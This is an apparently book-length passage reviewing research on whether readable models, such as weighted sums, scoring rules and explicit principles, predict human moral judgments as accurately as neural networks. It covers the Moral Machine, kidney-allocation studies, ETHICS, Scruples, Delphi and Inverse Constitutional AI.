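A readable last layer on an opaque network counts as interpretable if people can check the layer's inputs. Suppose a hospital grades arthritis with a paper scoring system, and a radiologist ticks a box for "bone spur". Nobody can write down exactly how she recognises a bone spur, but the scoring system is still interpretable because another radiologist can look at the same x-ray and disagree with her. The case is similar when a network fills in the box, provided its score responds to bone spurs and little else. The ten clinical signs for knees are good candidates for checkable inputs, since radiologists already judge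 them one at a time. The bird models fail this test when their "curved beak" score responds to whether the bird looks like a species that has a curved beak, rather than to the beak itself.

By this standard, an accurate bottleneck model shows that people could write down the last step of a judgment, once someone or something else has recognised the relevant features. A moral rule such as "do not humiliate people" has the same limit. It is short and explicit, but whoever applies it must be able to recognise humiliation.

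## Do simple rules predict moral choices when cases are described by a few features?

When a moral dilemma is described by a few features, such as who is in danger and who is breaking the law, a readable model can predict people's choices about as accurately as a black box. The best evidence comes from the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected about 40 million decisions about self-driving cars from people in more than 200 countries. But the readable model that matched the black box's accuracy on this data has 211 weights, and researchers used the black box to build it.

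### Adding up pedestrians

In each Moral Machine dilemma, a self-driving car is going to kill somebody, and the player decides whether it should stay in its lane or swerve. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, used the 15,226,477 decisions in which the car was empty and had to hit one of two groups of pedestrians. Each group was drawn from 20 types of character, including girls, old women, doctors, criminals, dogs and cats. The pictures also showed which group the car was heading for and whether each group was crossing legally, illegally or where there was no signal.

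The readable model gives each group a value:

$$v_{\text{group}} = \sum_i u_i\, l_i + \sum_m \lambda_m f_m$$

In the first sum, *l* is the number of characters of a given type in the group and *u* is the weight of one such character. In the second, *f* is 1 if a moral principle applies to the group and 0 if it doesn't, and λ is that principle's weight. One principle counts against a group if the car would have to swerve to save it, and the other counts against a group if its members are crossing illegally. The formula that scoring systems use then turns the left group's value minus the right group's into the probability that a player saves the left group.

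Agrawal and colleagues call the first sum "utilitarian", because it adds up who would survive, and the second "deontological", after theories on which some acts are wrong whatever their consequences. They fitted each sum alone and then both together as a "hybrid" with 22 weights. "Utilitarian" is a loose name, since the weights come from players' choices, and players valued athletes above large people. In an earlier paper, *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling*, Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) also tried giving every character the same weight, human or animal. That model predicted only 57.1% of choices correctly, on a slightly smaller part of the data.

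The black box was a neural network with 42 inputs: 20 character counts for each group, the car's direction and the crossing signal. It used the same information as the hybrid model but could combine it in any way. Agrawal and colleagues trained every model on about 80% of the dilemmas and tested it on the rest.

| Model | Weights | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological | 2 | 63.0% | 0.631 |
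| Utilitarian | 20 | 71.9% | 0.779 |
| Hybrid | 22 | 75.6% | 0.814 |
| Hybrid with six contrasts added | 28 | 76.0% | 0.823 |
| Final readable model | 211 | 76.8% | 0.830 |
| Neural network | over 3,000 | 76.8% | 0.833 |
| Look-up table, scored on its own data | | 80.4% | 0.890 |

The look-up table predicts the majority's answer to each dilemma. About a fifth of decisions went against that majority, so no model that uses only these features could exceed 80.4% accuracy on this data. The realistic limit for new dilemmas is lower, because the table gets some of its accuracy by memorising answers. For example, if only one player saw a dilemma, the table predicts that player's answer perfectly.

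### Scientific regret minimization

The hybrid model was only 1.2 points behind the network, but Agrawal and colleagues wanted to know what the network had found. Modellers usually look for the cases where their model's predictions are furthest from the data. In a very large dataset, those cases are often flukes. Suppose *f* is the true share of people who would choose to save a group, *g* is the model's prediction, and *y* is the share observed, which differs from *f* by random noise with variance σ². Then the average squared error is

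$$E[(y-g)^2] = E[(f-g)^2] + \sigma^2$$

Only the first term on the right is error caused by the model. The more dilemmas there are, the more likely noise is to cause the largest errors.

The hybrid made its worst error on a dilemma in which a car was heading for a man, a woman, a girl and a male executive, with a dog and three cats on the other side. Of the 649 players who saw it, 99.4% chose to kill the four people. Agrawal and colleagues found 44 similar dilemmas, in which only 11% to 26% of players did so. Chance is very unlikely to produce such a result with 649 players, so a fault in the records seems likelier, but changing the model to fit the result would have been a mistake in either case.

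They therefore compared the readable model with the network instead of with the data. A network trained on millions of decisions smooths over flukes like this one, and it predicted that 17% would kill the humans. "Regret" refers to errors that the model could have avoided. The method, which they call scientific regret minimization, goes like this:

1. Train a black box on a large dataset, and fit a readable model to the same data.
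2. List the cases where the two models' predictions differ most.
3. Look for something those cases have in common, name it, and add it to the readable model as a new term.
4. Refit the readable model and repeat until it predicts as well as the black box.

In the first round, the biggest differences came from dilemmas with a human crossing illegally and an animal crossing legally. The hybrid's penalties for swerving and for illegal crossing outweighed the difference in value between the human and the animal, so it often predicted that players would save the animal, when most saved the human. Another group of errors came from dilemmas between old and young people. The Moral Machine's designers had deliberately varied both of these contrasts, along with four others: more against fewer, men against women, fit against fat, and high status against low. Agrawal and colleagues added all six to the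 hybrid.

In the second round, they added contrasts that the designers had not deliberately varied, such as pregnant women against other people. In the third and fourth, they added conjunctions, which apply only when a contrast occurs with a particular signal or car direction. With these additions, the readable model matched the network at 76.8%.

The two models still make different predictions for some dilemmas. In one, 27% of players chose to kill the group on the left. The network predicted 28% and the final readable model predicted 56%. The models are equally accurate overall because such cases are rare, and because accuracy depends only on which side of 50% a prediction falls.

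### A man and a dog

Suppose the car is heading for a man who is crossing illegally, and a dog is crossing legally on the other side. In the final model, a man is worth 0.339 and a dog 0.333. The man loses 1.115 for crossing illegally and 0.427 because saving him requires a swerve:

$$0.339 - 0.333 - 1.115 - 0.427 = -1.536$$

This gives the man an 18% chance of being saved. But the model also has terms for dilemmas with only humans on one side and only animals on the other. The man gets 1.034 for being the human, 0.828 because the car is heading for the human, 0.313 because the human is crossing illegally, and 0.189 because both are true. These add up to 2.364, which raises his total to 0.828 and his chance to 70%. Among the players who saw this dilemma, 66% saved him.

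Repeating the calculation for each signal and each direction of the car shows what the extra terms do:

| Car is heading for | Man is crossing | Man saved, without human–animal terms | With them | Players who saved him |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the man | legally | 67% | 83% | 81% |
| the man | with no signal | 40% | 81% | 79% |
| the man | illegally | 18% | 70% | 66% |
| the dog | legally | 82% | 86% | 85% |
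| the dog | with no signal | 61% | 84% | 83% |
| the dog | illegally | 34% | 73% | 69% |

The man's predicted chance of being saved is nearly always above 50% with the extra terms, but depends heavily on the signal and the car's direction without them. An additive model fitted without these terms does somewhat better than the third column, because its other weights adjust to compensate for the missing terms, but it still gets the answer wrong. In the earlier paper, such a model gave a man a 31% chance of being saved over a cat in the same position as in the worked example, but 69% of players saved him.

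If the man is replaced with a criminal, who has a lower weight than other men, the predicted chance that he is saved over the dog falls from 70% to 60%. The final model also has separate terms for choices between criminals and animals, which lower the chance to 43%. Only 37% of players saved the criminal.

### Three effects in new participants

A search through millions of decisions can find patterns that exist only in that dataset, so Agrawal and colleagues preregistered predictions about three of their findings and recruited about 2,000 new participants to test them.

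In the first experiment, people chose whether to save a dog or a human, who was a criminal, a homeless man, an old man or an ordinary man. They saved the criminal less often in all 18 comparisons, by 9 to 24 percentage points. For example, when the human was crossing legally in the car's path, 89% saved an ordinary man and 65% saved a criminal. Agrawal and colleagues interpret this as dehumanization, because the general preference for humans over animals seems to apply only weakly to criminals.

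The second experiment compared a choice between a child and an old person with the same choice after an adult joined each side. An additive model predicts the same answer for both, because the two adults cancel out. Moral Machine players did answer both in much the same way, except when the child was crossing illegally. In those cases, they saved a boy in the car's path 64% of the time if he was alone, but 52% if an adult was with him. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that players excuse children for breaking a law they may not understand, but don't excuse the adult.

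With the new participants, three of the four predicted differences were statistically significant, and seven of the eight comparisons predicted to show no difference showed none. The percentages in the supplementary table are the opposite of what this explanation predicts, with children saved more often when an adult was present. The column headings were most likely swapped, because the main text describes the same pattern as in the original data. Still, this is the weakest of the three results.

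The third experiment concerned blame when there was no signal. If the car was heading for a woman rather than a man, or for an athlete rather than a large person, participants saved the person in its path about as often as the average of the legal and illegal cases. If it was heading for the person they valued less, they saved that person less often than the average. For example, they saved a man in its path 14% of the time, compared with an average of 25%. All eight predictions held. Agrawal and colleagues conjecture that participants wanted to save the other person and so assumed that the less valued person was at fault.

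These experiments make it unlikely that the patterns were noise. But the new participants saw the same kind of picture, made with the Moral Machine's own design tool, so the results don't show how people treat criminals or children in other settings.

### How short is the code?

The final model adds 189 weights to the hybrid's 22. They form 21 sets of nine, one set for each contrast, such as old against young, and eight of the nine weights in each set are for conjunctions. Three of the nine are redundant because the car must be heading for one group or the other. Each contrast therefore comes down to six numbers, one for every combination of signal and direction, as in the table for the man and the dog. With at most 148 independent numbers, the model is about as long as Hoadley's Fat Scorecard and just as hard to keep in mind.

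A single weight is also hard to interpret, because its meaning depends on all the other terms that apply at the same time. In the final model, a dog has a weight of 0.333 and a homeless person 0.208. In another model that Agrawal and colleagues fitted to the same decisions with different extra terms, the dog has 0.152 and the homeless person 0.404. The dog's higher weight in the final model therefore doesn't by itself show that players valued dogs more than homeless people.

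A code with only the first 22 weights is 75.6% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. The other 189 weights add 1.2 points, or 12 decisions in a thousand. Someone who wanted rules to remember might gladly give those up, but they include choices between humans and animals. Most people would at once reject a code that kills a man to save a cat because the man crossed on red, even though its overall accuracy is nearly as good.

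One short rule, to save humans before animals almost regardless of who is breaking the law, recovers most of that loss. The rule is short because English has words for "human" and "animal". Agrawal and colleagues say that a model starting from counts of 20 characters would need at least a twenty-way interaction to check that one side contains no animals and the other no humans. They also tried an automatic method that began with 1,562 terms, including all combinations of two or three features, and repeatedly dropped those that didn't seem to matter. It ended with 181 terms and an accuracy of 75.8%, slightly worse than the hybrid with six well-chosen contrasts. The number of rules a code needs therefore depends on the concepts available for stating them.

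### What the black box was for

Without the network, Agrawal and colleagues would have had little reason to think the hybrid could be improved. The look-up table showed that the hybrid could improve by at most 4.8 points, but not how much of that gap was memorised noise. The network showed that at least 1.2 of those points were predictable and which dilemmas they came from.

The network was more useful for some discoveries than for others. Anyone who had read about the experiment's design could have added the six contrasts without the network. Agrawal and colleagues report that in the first round, the simple model's largest errors against the raw data shared themes with its largest differences from the network. The two diverged in later rounds, when the remaining patterns were subtler.

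The method works only with a great many decisions. In the earlier paper, the network overtook the additive models only after about 100,000 decisions. Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, describe the same pattern in choices between gambles. In a 2015 competition with 90 pairs of gambles to learn from, theories by psychologists and economists generally beat machine learning. With over 10,000 pairs, a neural network beat every existing theory, although a mixture of the classic theories could equal it. A laboratory study of a few hundred people might therefore find that simple rules predict moral choices better than a black box only because the black box had too few examples.

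How well a simple model predicts also depends on its assumptions. Wiedeman, Wang and Kruger (2020), in *Modeling of moral decisions with deep learning*, simulated populations of Moral Machine players, which let them control how the players decided. Deep networks predicted choices better than a structured statistical model when that model's assumptions didn't match how the simulated players decided.

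Researchers have also used scientific regret minimization outside ethics. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) describes a network trained on 82.8 million moves in the game 4-in-a-row, which revealed failures in a model of human planning that were hidden in the raw data. According to Binz, Rmus and colleagues (2025), in *Automated scientific minimization of regret*, the method has not spread because it needs a large dataset and someone to find patterns in the errors by hand. They replaced the custom-trained network with Centaur, a model already trained on many psychology experiments, and had a language model revise the readable model. After five rounds, the readable models fitted people's choices between products nearly as well as Centaur did, and the best one fitted slightly better than Centaur. Nobody has shown that this works for moral choices, where a language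 model would be choosing which moral concepts to add.

### A small transformer

Goel, Das and Chopra (2026), in *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making*, trained a two-layer transformer with about 104,000 parameters on a different part of the Moral Machine data. It correctly predicted 77.1% of decisions in held-out scenarios, and a larger version reached 77.5%. These figures aren't directly comparable with Agrawal and colleagues' 76.8%, because the two teams selected and split the data differently. Still, the results suggest that a much larger and newer kind of network predicts these decisions little better than the model with 211 weights.

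Goel and colleagues present the model as evidence that a model can be transparent and still predict accurately. It is small for a transformer, but its 104,000 parameters are too many for anyone to follow, so they had to study it with separate tools. They used one of these to find 45 neurons that seemed to compute the characters' moral weights. Switching those neurons off hardly changed the model's choices, so most of the calculation must happen elsewhere or have a backup.

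Another of their results is better evidence for simple rules. They extracted one weight per character from the transformer and decided each dilemma by adding up the weights of the characters on each side. These sums matched the transformer's choice in 92.1% of cases, compared with 77.7% for always choosing the more common answer. A list of characters and weights therefore captures most of what the transformer learned.

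### Who should get the kidney?

The Moral Machine models predict the same answer for everyone, but people disagree. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the American public about which of two patients should get a kidney. The patients' profiles listed six features, including the years of life a transplant would add, number of dependents, time on the waiting list and past serious crimes.

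The interviewees disagreed about which features mattered, and those who agreed often had different reasons. Some counted a long wait because they saw it as a sign of urgent need, and others because they thought it fair to serve people in turn. Half of the interviewees used thresholds or otherwise departed from simple proportions. One counted dependents as a yes-or-no matter, because he or she thought losing a parent was so terrible for a child that it made little difference whether a patient had one child or two. Others cared about dependents only if they were young, which is an interaction. Four people changed their opinions during the interview, and six were unsure of their judgments. Many thought that adding up weighted features best described what they did, but they couldn't give the weights.

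Keswani and colleagues conclude that linear models are too simple to model moral choices, and that rules covering every situation might be impossibly numerous and would have to differ from person to person. Their criticism of linear models doesn't apply to generalized additive models (GAMs) with interaction terms, which can represent what the study's participants described.

Cousins, Keswani and colleagues built a model of roughly this kind in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (2025). The model turns each feature of a patient into points, using a curve that may be flat in places but never changes direction. One feature can alter the curves for the others. The patient with more points gets the kidney. They fitted a separate model to each of 55 people, who averaged over 300 choices each, and tested it on 30% of that person's choices.

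| Model | Average accuracy, 15 people, four features | Average accuracy, 40 people, five features |
|---|---|---|
| Points with curves and one interacting feature | 90% | 90% |
| Logistic regression | 90% | 89% |
| Small neural network | 89% | 86% |
| Random forest | 86% | 85% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% |

The simple additive models did at least as well as the black boxes here. But each black box learned from only about 250 choices, and the Moral Machine results suggest that black boxes need far more data to be competitive. Decision trees did worst, so adding up points predicted these people's choices better than a chain of if-then questions did.

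The thresholds and interactions that people described in interviews made little difference to accuracy, since logistic regression has neither and was at most a point less accurate. One reason may be that the profiles were coarse. The smaller study had only 81 possible patients because each feature had three possible values, such as zero, one or two dependents, and a straight line through three values can't differ much from a threshold.

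The richer model did reveal more about how particular people chose. For one participant, the years of life gained mattered only if the patient had no dependents, and going from no dependents to one counted for much more than going from one to two. The model predicted 78% of that person's choices, compared with 76% for logistic regression, which couldn't show either pattern. Accuracy alone can't establish whether such a model describes how the person thinks.

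Both kidney studies had average accuracies well above the 77% for the Moral Machine. The tasks are too different for an exact comparison, but one likely reason for the gap is that each kidney model had to predict only one person's choices. Some of the apparent noise in the Moral Machine data probably comes from people who consistently disagree with the majority.

### Who chose the features?

Researchers had already reduced the cases to a few features before any of these models received them, and one can object that this reduction required most of the moral judgment. The Moral Machine's designers chose to tell players whether a pedestrian is a doctor, but not whether she is running to help somebody. Players who see a criminal don't have to ask what he did or whether he deserves the label.

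This objection applies especially to the six contrasts. Agrawal and colleagues are right that players were sensitive to them, but the designers had used the same contrasts to generate the dilemmas, so the data were full of cases in which they mattered. By adding the contrasts, the researchers partly rediscovered the design of the experiment. That isn't true of the later findings, such as that players treated children differently depending on whether an adult was with them.

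Goel and colleagues hypothesised that moral reasoning comes down to who is affected, how many there are and which side they are on, so they designed the transformer's inputs to represent these things. Its 77% accuracy can't confirm the hypothesis, because the dilemmas contain little else.

In the kidney interviews, some people wanted more information than the profiles gave, and thought it might change their minds. Others used a listed feature as a proxy for one that wasn't listed. One had said that a patient's working hours shouldn't matter, but then used them as a sign of quality of life. Leaving a feature out is also a moral decision. For example, the profiles didn't mention race, and almost all the interviewees agreed that it should play no part.

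The objection limits what the results show, but it doesn't make them trivial. The network had the same features as the readable model and could have revealed that players combined them in ways no person could write down. Instead, it showed mostly a weighted sum, a few contrasts and some exceptions. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that interpretable models can match black boxes "if given structured features", the same condition as in Rudin's 2019 claim.

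Some real decisions involve cases that are already described by a few features. Transplant services use scoring models that estimate how much a patient would benefit, and a committee revising such a score starts from features that doctors have recorded. Someone deciding whether a friend broke a promise or only misunderstood it has no recorded features to start from.

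## Do simple rules predict moral judgments about cases told in words?

A model that gives each word a fixed weight predicts moral judgments about stories much less accurately than a neural network does. Rules can do better if a language model first reads the story and records its features. But the tests of this approach are small, and they don't show how close its accuracy can come to that of a black box trained on many examples.

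A story doesn't come with a list of its features, so whoever hears it has to notice what matters. For example, it is usually fine to keep a penny found on the street, but not the cash from a wallet found there. One difference is that the finder could probably return the wallet, but that fact is in neither description.

### Adding up words

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a collection of more than 130,000 examples for testing whether models can predict common moral judgments. In one part, a narrator describes doing something, and the model has to predict whether people would call it clearly wrong. In another, the model has to recognise reasonable excuses. For example, if a friend asks you to walk the dog, having walked it half an hour ago is a reasonable excuse, but the neighbours not walking theirs isn't.

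ETHICS measures how closely a model matches the values of English speakers in the United States, Canada and Great Britain, not how ethical the model is. LaCroix and Luccioni (2022), in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, argue that no benchmark could measure how ethical a model is, and that it is better to ask whose values the model matches.

Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2020) used less tidy material in *Scruples*. They collected 32,766 stories from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. Other members vote on whether the author, the other person, everybody or nobody was wrong, or say that the story needs more information. Lourie and colleagues also paired up 10,000 short descriptions of actions and asked crowdworkers which action in each pair was less ethical. In one pair, all five workers thought it worse to tell a mother and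 grandmother to keep their toddler quiet in a library than to put parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs.

Both teams compared models that use little or no information about word order with transformers trained on the same examples. The Scruples scores are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and here weight every possible verdict equally, however rare.

| Task | Guessing | Best word-based model | Best transformer trained on the examples |
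|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS: was the narrator clearly wrong? | 50% | 62.9% | 90.4% |
| ETHICS: the same question, harder cases | 50% | 44.0% | 63.4% |
| Scruples: which of two actions is worse? | 0.505 | 0.643 | 0.783 |
| Scruples: who was wrong in this dispute? | 0.191 | 0.229 | 0.305 |

On the pairs of actions, the word-based model beat guessing by about half as much as the network did. Some verbs help predict which action is judged worse. "Ruining" appeared in 110 actions, and 92 of them were the worse of their pair. But the most common verb, "wanting", barely helps, since 57% of the actions containing it were the better of their pair. On whole disputes, words alone were hardly better than guessing.

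The ETHICS comparison is somewhat biased against word-based models. Workers often wrote two similar stories with opposite labels, and Hendrycks and colleagues chose the harder cases by filtering out those that could be labeled from superficial cues. This probably explains why the word-based model scored below 50% on the harder cases. But word counting also failed on the Reddit disputes, which nobody designed to defeat it.

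Language models have improved enormously since these networks appeared in 2019, while a sum of word weights still can't represent who did what to whom, so the gap is probably wider now. Simple models may fail because they can't follow the story, rather than because the moral judgment is too complex for them. A word-based model would also struggle to identify the winner of a football match from a long account of it. Lourie and colleagues suspect that much of the difficulty of the disputes they studied lies in following the story, because the networks did far better on short descriptions of actions.

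Disagreement limits the scores very differently in the two datasets. Hendrycks and colleagues discarded cases that people disagreed about, and kept a long story only if at least 95% of voters gave the same verdict. Even so, annotators in India matched only 93.9% of the labels for the narrators' stories. Lourie and colleagues kept the divisive cases. They estimated that a model that knew exactly how opinion divides on each case, but not which people voted, would score 0.846 on the pairs and 0.707 on the disputes. Real people scored 0.804 and 0.490. The best network did nearly as well as people on the pairs but much worse on the disputes.

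### Delphi

In 1951 the philosopher John Rawls proposed collecting people's judgments about many cases and looking for the principles behind them. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) presents Delphi as a large-scale version of this idea. Delphi is a network with 11 billion parameters, trained on a collection of 1.7 million judgments called the Norm Bank. It learns patterns in the judgments but doesn't state them as principles.

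The Norm Bank contains fewer independent judgments than its size suggests. Jiang and colleagues built it from four earlier datasets, including part of ETHICS, and multiplied the examples by rewording them. For instance, they turned "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" into "it is rude to protect the feelings of others" and trained Delphi to agree with the first and disagree with the second.

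Delphi predicts that killing a bear is wrong, killing one to save a child is okay, and killing one to please a child is wrong. A scoring system that gives each phrase a fixed number of points would have trouble reproducing all three judgments. Pleasing a child is normally good, so that phrase would earn points and make killing the bear look better. This is an interaction, because the value of pleasing the child depends on what one does to achieve it.

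Jiang and colleagues wrote 259 cases by adding details to simple actions. Whenever a detail changed people's judgment, Delphi's prediction moved in the same direction. It matched both the direction and the size of the change 74.5% of the time.

Crowdworkers judged 92.8% of Delphi's answers to new Norm Bank cases plausible, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4, a general-purpose language model from 2023, and 60.2% for its predecessor GPT-3. This was a fairly lenient test, and the GPT models had not seen how the Norm Bank labels its cases. When Jiang and colleagues put some labelled examples in GPT-3's prompt, its score rose to 82.8%, so much of Delphi's lead may come from knowing the dataset's conventions. Today's models are also much stronger than GPT-4. The Norm Bank has no single rate of agreement among annotators to serve as a ceiling, because its four sources collected their labels in different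 ways.

More training data helped Delphi surprisingly little. It scored 86.9% in an automatic evaluation with 0.1% of the training examples (roughly 1,700) and 93.2% with all of them. The underlying network had already learned a great deal about language and everyday life from other text, whereas a rule list starts without that knowledge.

### Delphi's mistakes and ten explicit rules

Delphi made some errors that people would hardly ever make, and it had particular trouble with extreme cases such as "performing genocide if it creates jobs". Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that Delphi accepted spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children and objected only at $15 billion. According to Discover Magazine's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas*, Delphi's developers said it struggled with unlawful acts such as running a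 red light, which an emergency might justify but being in a hurry never would.

Jiang and colleagues also tested Delphi for prejudice, using 8,094 statements that combined 38 human rights with 213 kinds of people, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi rejected 1.3% of the statements overall, but 6.1% of those about people described by their wealth or class. Changing "have" to "should have" lowered the overall figure to 0.2%, so some of the rejections may have described how the world treats people. Delphi also rated eating with the left hand in India as normal, though many people there find it offensive. Most of the judgments it was trained on came from educated white Americans.

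A readable model can rule out some errors in advance. Hendrycks and colleagues found that one of their networks rated winning $100,000 as more pleasant than winning $101,101. A GAM whose curve for money can only rise would never rate the smaller prize higher.

Jiang and colleagues tried to get the same kind of protection by adding ten rules from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill" and "do not cause pain". Their hybrid works like this:

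1. A program splits a case into parts and rewords it. "Shooting a bear to save your child" contains "shooting a bear" and "save your child".
2. Delphi judges the whole case, the parts and the rewordings.
3. Another network lists likely causes and effects of the event, and the program searches the list for terms connected with Gert's rules. Each rule then gives its own verdict.
4. The program finds verdicts that conflict and drops some of them, keeping as many as it can. The majority of the remaining verdicts decides.

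In the third step, a stronger consideration can also override a rule. If the event suggests protecting someone more strongly than it suggests killing, the verdict is likely to be neutral.

The hybrid was 3.7 points more accurate than Delphi on a set of difficult cases and 2.0 points less accurate on the Norm Bank. The gain may be partly an artefact, because the difficult cases came from questions Delphi had found hard, and almost any change to a model tends to help on cases chosen for its mistakes. The comparison also doesn't show how well Gert's rules would predict judgments on their own. A person can see which verdicts conflicted and which the program dropped, but most of those verdicts come from Delphi, and the program needs another network to determine whether "do not cause pain" applies.

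### When should a rule give way?

Most people accept "don't cut in line" and also accept many exceptions to it. Jin, Levine and colleagues (2022), in *When to Make Exceptions*, built a test called MoralExceptQA from 148 short cases in which somebody might break one of three rules: don't cut in line, don't interfere with other people's property, and don't cannonball into the pool at a summer camp. The researchers made up the last rule so that models would be unlikely to have read about it.

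| Case | People who would allow it |
|---|---|
| Skipping the line when one's flight leaves in three hours | 5% |
| Skipping the line because one is diabetic and urgently needs sugar | 88% |
| Breaking all of a neighbour's windows for $100 | 3% |
| Painting over a mural by the neighbour's daughter because a stranger will otherwise kill one's son | 87% |
| Cannonballing with a big splash but little noise, when the rule protects artwork from splashes | 32% |
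| Cannonballing to escape a bee, when the rule protects children in an art tent from noise | 70% |

The correct answer for each case is the one most of the American participants gave. In the bee case, a model's answer counts as correct even though 30% of them answered differently.

A model that never allowed an exception would match the majority's judgment in 61% of the cases. It would match 80% of the cases about property, but do no better than guessing on those about cutting in line or cannonballing into a pool. Jin and colleagues chose the cases to test the limits of the rules, so strict rules would do better in ordinary life.

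The cases vary in whether breaking the rule would defeat its purpose, who would benefit, and who would be harmed. That suggests a short rule, which is to allow an exception if it does little to defeat the original rule's purpose or if somebody's need is great enough. This is harder to apply than to state, because one has to know why the camp made its rule. The quiet child with the big splash, for example, would be fine if the camp were worried about noise.

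Jin and colleagues used considerations like these to guide a language model through several steps of reasoning before it gave its verdict. Its F1 score was 6.2 points higher than that of the best of seven existing models. This suggests that naming the right factors helps, but the language model still weighed them in a way nobody could inspect.

### Letting a language model fill in the features

A more readable design uses the language model only to recognise the features and an explicit formula to weigh them. *Morality is Contextual* (Morlat, Nahon and colleagues, December 2025) tested a system of this kind called COMETH. The researchers wrote 300 one-sentence stories, 50 for each of six actions that break a moral rule, such as stealing, euthanasia and lying out of self-interest. The 101 participants, mostly French and Spanish, each read 50 stories and answered "blame", "neutral" or "support"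 to each.

For each action, COMETH first sorts the stories into groups with similar verdicts. If *p* is the share of people who gave each verdict on a new story, and *q* is the share in an existing group, it measures the difference as

$$D = \sum_{v} p(v)\,\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

where *v* runs over the three verdicts. In one story, a farmer shoots a stranger who is walking toward his barn late at night. Of the participants who read it, 18% blamed him, 24% were neutral and 59% supported him. In the closest group, the shares are 8%, 33% and 59%. This gives a *D* of about 0.06, below the limit of 0.12, so the story joins that group.

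Next, a language model reads the groups and suggests five factual features for each, such as "armed attacker" or "explicit consent only". It then marks each feature as present or absent in each story. Finally, a readable model learns a weight for each feature and uses the weights to assign each story to a group. It predicts that group's most common verdict.

Morlat and colleagues report that COMETH agrees with the majority about 60% of the time, while language models asked directly agree about 30% of the time. But in calculating the 30%, they seem to have counted a model's failure to give one of the three verdicts as a mistake. One small model failed to give a verdict in 20% to 55% of cases, depending on the prompt. Qwen, the largest of the three models they tested, always gave one. The table compares Qwen alone with COMETH using Qwen to find the features, averaged over the prompts.

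| Action | Qwen alone | COMETH with Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Killing to protect | 54% | 91% |
| Stealing | 34% | 79% |
| Euthanasia | 15% | 67% |
| Illegal protest | 62% | 54% |
| Lying to support someone | 59% | 35% |
| Lying out of self-interest | 44% | 31% |
| Average | 45% | 59% |

The readable model was much better on three actions and worse on the other three. It also had an advantage unrelated to readability, because it was trained on these participants' verdicts while Qwen was given none of them. A fairer comparison would use a network trained on the same verdicts, or Qwen with some of them in its prompt. Without such a comparison, we can't tell what share of a black box's predictive power COMETH recovers. Qwen was also much weaker than the strongest language models of 2025.

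COMETH's own score may be too high. The language model apparently suggested features after reading all the stories sorted by verdict, including those later used for testing. Some of the features for stealing, such as "fruit from stall" and "bicycle for transport", look like descriptions of single stories. Such features can help identify a story without being reasons for its verdict, as with leakage in the bird models.

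Most of the loss in accuracy occurs before the final step. When a story's group is already known, that group's most common verdict matches the majority about 90% of the time. COMETH reaches only 59% because the features often aren't enough to identify the right group.

Morlat and colleagues also tried the contextual features they had assigned by hand when they wrote the stories. Average agreement was also 59% with these features. It was 94% for illegal protests and 90% for euthanasia, where a short list of circumstances evidently covers most of what people care about. For lies out of self-interest it was only 20%, worse than picking one of the three verdicts at random. Perhaps people judge such lies by something that neither the researchers nor the language models listed. But only about 17 people judged each story, so some of the majority verdicts may have been different with other participants.

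### Writing preferences down as principles

Companies that build chatbots collect huge numbers of human choices between two answers to the same question, and train black boxes called reward models to predict them. These preferences are not moral judgments, since a person may prefer an answer because it is shorter, more confident or better organised. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) looks for readable features inside such a model. One feature associated with human approval responds to privacy and respectful communication, and another to calculations and programming. *SparseRM* (2025) predicts preferences from a small number of such features. For questions that test truthfulness, these included features for negation, joking and untrue remarks.

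This work is still relevant, because it tests whether a few written principles can stand in for a large collection of human choices. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, look for the list of principles *c* that best allows a language model to reproduce the choices:

$$\max_{c}\ \text{agreement}\big(p_o,\ p_M(c)\big) \quad \text{with at most } n \text{ principles}$$

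Here *p*ₒ stands for the original choices and *p*_M(*c*) for the choices a language model *M* makes when it follows the list. A language model first suggests principles that could explain individual choices, such as "select the more polite output". The method then merges near-duplicates, tests how often each principle leads to the answer people chose, and keeps the best.

Findeis and colleagues used 648 pairs of answers, each judged by four people, and took the majority's choice, breaking ties at random. A language model given the principles did about as well as one told only to choose the better answer. This is weak evidence for the principles, since the model's choices already matched most of these preferences without them. They therefore reversed all the labels, so that the model could succeed only by following principles that went against its usual choices. It matched 61% of the reversed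 labels with the principles and 34% without them.

The model's own judgments matched 34% of the reversed labels, and therefore 66% of the original ones, which is 16 points better than guessing. The principles did 11 points better than guessing on the reversed labels, so as a rough estimate they captured about 70% of the predictive power of the model's own judgment. A smaller version of the experiment gave nearly the same share.

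A well-trained reward model would be harder for the principles to beat. Findeis and colleagues found that a reward model fine-tuned on their small datasets did worse than the principles, but they acknowledge that one trained on extensive data might do better.

The results also depend on which model applies the principles. GPT-4o wrote the principles for the reversed labels and could follow them, but GPT-3.5, an older model, did no better than chance with the same text. Claude models did better than GPT-3.5 but still lost some accuracy. Findeis and colleagues note that a list of principles can be ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete, and the model applying it has to interpret it.

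## What does equal accuracy show about how moral judgment works?

A weighted sum may predict people's moral choices as well as a black box does, but that is weak evidence that people decide by adding up weights. A simple formula can reproduce most of the answers of a complicated process, and noise in the answers hides much of what the formula gets wrong. If the black box predicts better, that is equally weak evidence that no rules exist.

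### Copying the answers without the process

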